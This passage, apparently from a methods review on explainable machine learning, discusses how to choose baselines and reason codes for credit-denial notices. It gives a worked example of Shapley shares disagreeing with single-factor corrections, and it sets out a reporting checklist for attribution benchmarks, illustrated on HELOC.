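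Shanklin and colleagues use as their case study the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by grouping related features into factors, then using Shapley values to divide the difference in log-odds between the applicant and an approved reference profile among the factors. The notice then names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues ask which parts of this procedure the setting justifies.

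The lender's notice has to explain why an application was refused instead of approved, and it should help applicants see where they fell short. Both aims favour using an applicant who only just qualified as the baseline. One of the two examples in the official guidance uses the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a baseline, but its worked illustration uses a strong applicant, at the 75th percentile on every measure.

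Using Shapley values is harder to justify. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. The table compares each factor's Shapley share with the improvement from correcting that factor alone.

| Factor | Shapley share | Improvement if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
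| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice that gives two reasons would name late payments and inquiries if it were based on the first column, and the other two factors if it were based on the second. The feature agreement between the two rankings at k = 2 is therefore 0. If the applicant missed approval by 3.5, correcting either factor that the Shapley notice omits would be enough, but correcting either one it names would not. An applicant who received the Shapley notice would have no reason to check their credit use, even if the lender had recorded it wrongly.

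Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat interactions between factors, and they do not conclude that lenders should rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one does not remove the penalty, so that ranking would omit both. When two criteria give different rankings, the evaluator should find the choice on which the criteria differ and look for a reason in the setting to prefer one option. If there is none, the evaluator should report both rankings.

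### What to report

Sarpong and Commey argue that every local additive attribution method rests on assumptions and that a heatmap or ranking means little without them. They organise their survey around five choices, which lead to a ten-item reporting checklist:

- what it means for a feature to be absent;
- the baseline;
- the path from the baseline to the input, for methods such as Integrated Gradients;
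- the distribution of altered inputs, for methods such as LIME;
- the quantity that a method such as layer-wise relevance propagation passes back through the network.

These choices describe the methods under test, and a comparison should state them for every candidate.

Scoring against a reference involves more choices. The table applies eight items to OpenXAI's results for logistic regression on HELOC, the home-loan dataset.

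| Item | What to state | HELOC example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | what users want to know, and for changes of what size | which features would move the prediction most if they changed slightly |
| Output | logit, probability or log-odds, and for which class | log-odds of repayment |
| Units | how the evaluator scaled the features | each feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
| Reference | the attribution treated as correct, and how it was computed | the model's coefficients, identical for every applicant |
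| Measure | formula, k, treatment of signs and ties, averaging | feature agreement by absolute value, apparently averaged over k = 1 to 6, then over applicants |
| Scale | raw or corrected, and what 0 and 1 mean | raw; the reference scores 1.000 against itself |
| Chance level | the score of a random attribution | 0.149 |
| Second reference | the ranking against an attribution from another family | against gradient × input, the gradient falls from 1.000 to 0.205 |

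The range of k and the question in the first row are reconstructions. Agarwal and colleagues present the coefficients as a ground truth without relating them to small changes, and a reader with a lender's question could easily misread the table.

Below this table, the evaluator should list the checks that did not use gradients, with their settings and any failures. For HELOC, sensible checks would be a hand-set linear model with the same 23 features, a test that changes one feature at a time by an amount that matters to applicants, and AXE. If a method ranks near the top against the gradient but fails one of these checks, the evaluator should add a sentence on the likely cause, whether that is a wrong baseline, a software fault or a test that measures something different.

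The second reference is the easiest item for evaluators to add. They have usually already computed gradient × input or SHAP as a candidate, so they only need to run the agreement measure again with it as the reference. The second reference should come from a different family than the first, because replacing the gradient with SmoothGrad on a logistic regression model would leave every rank-based score unchanged.
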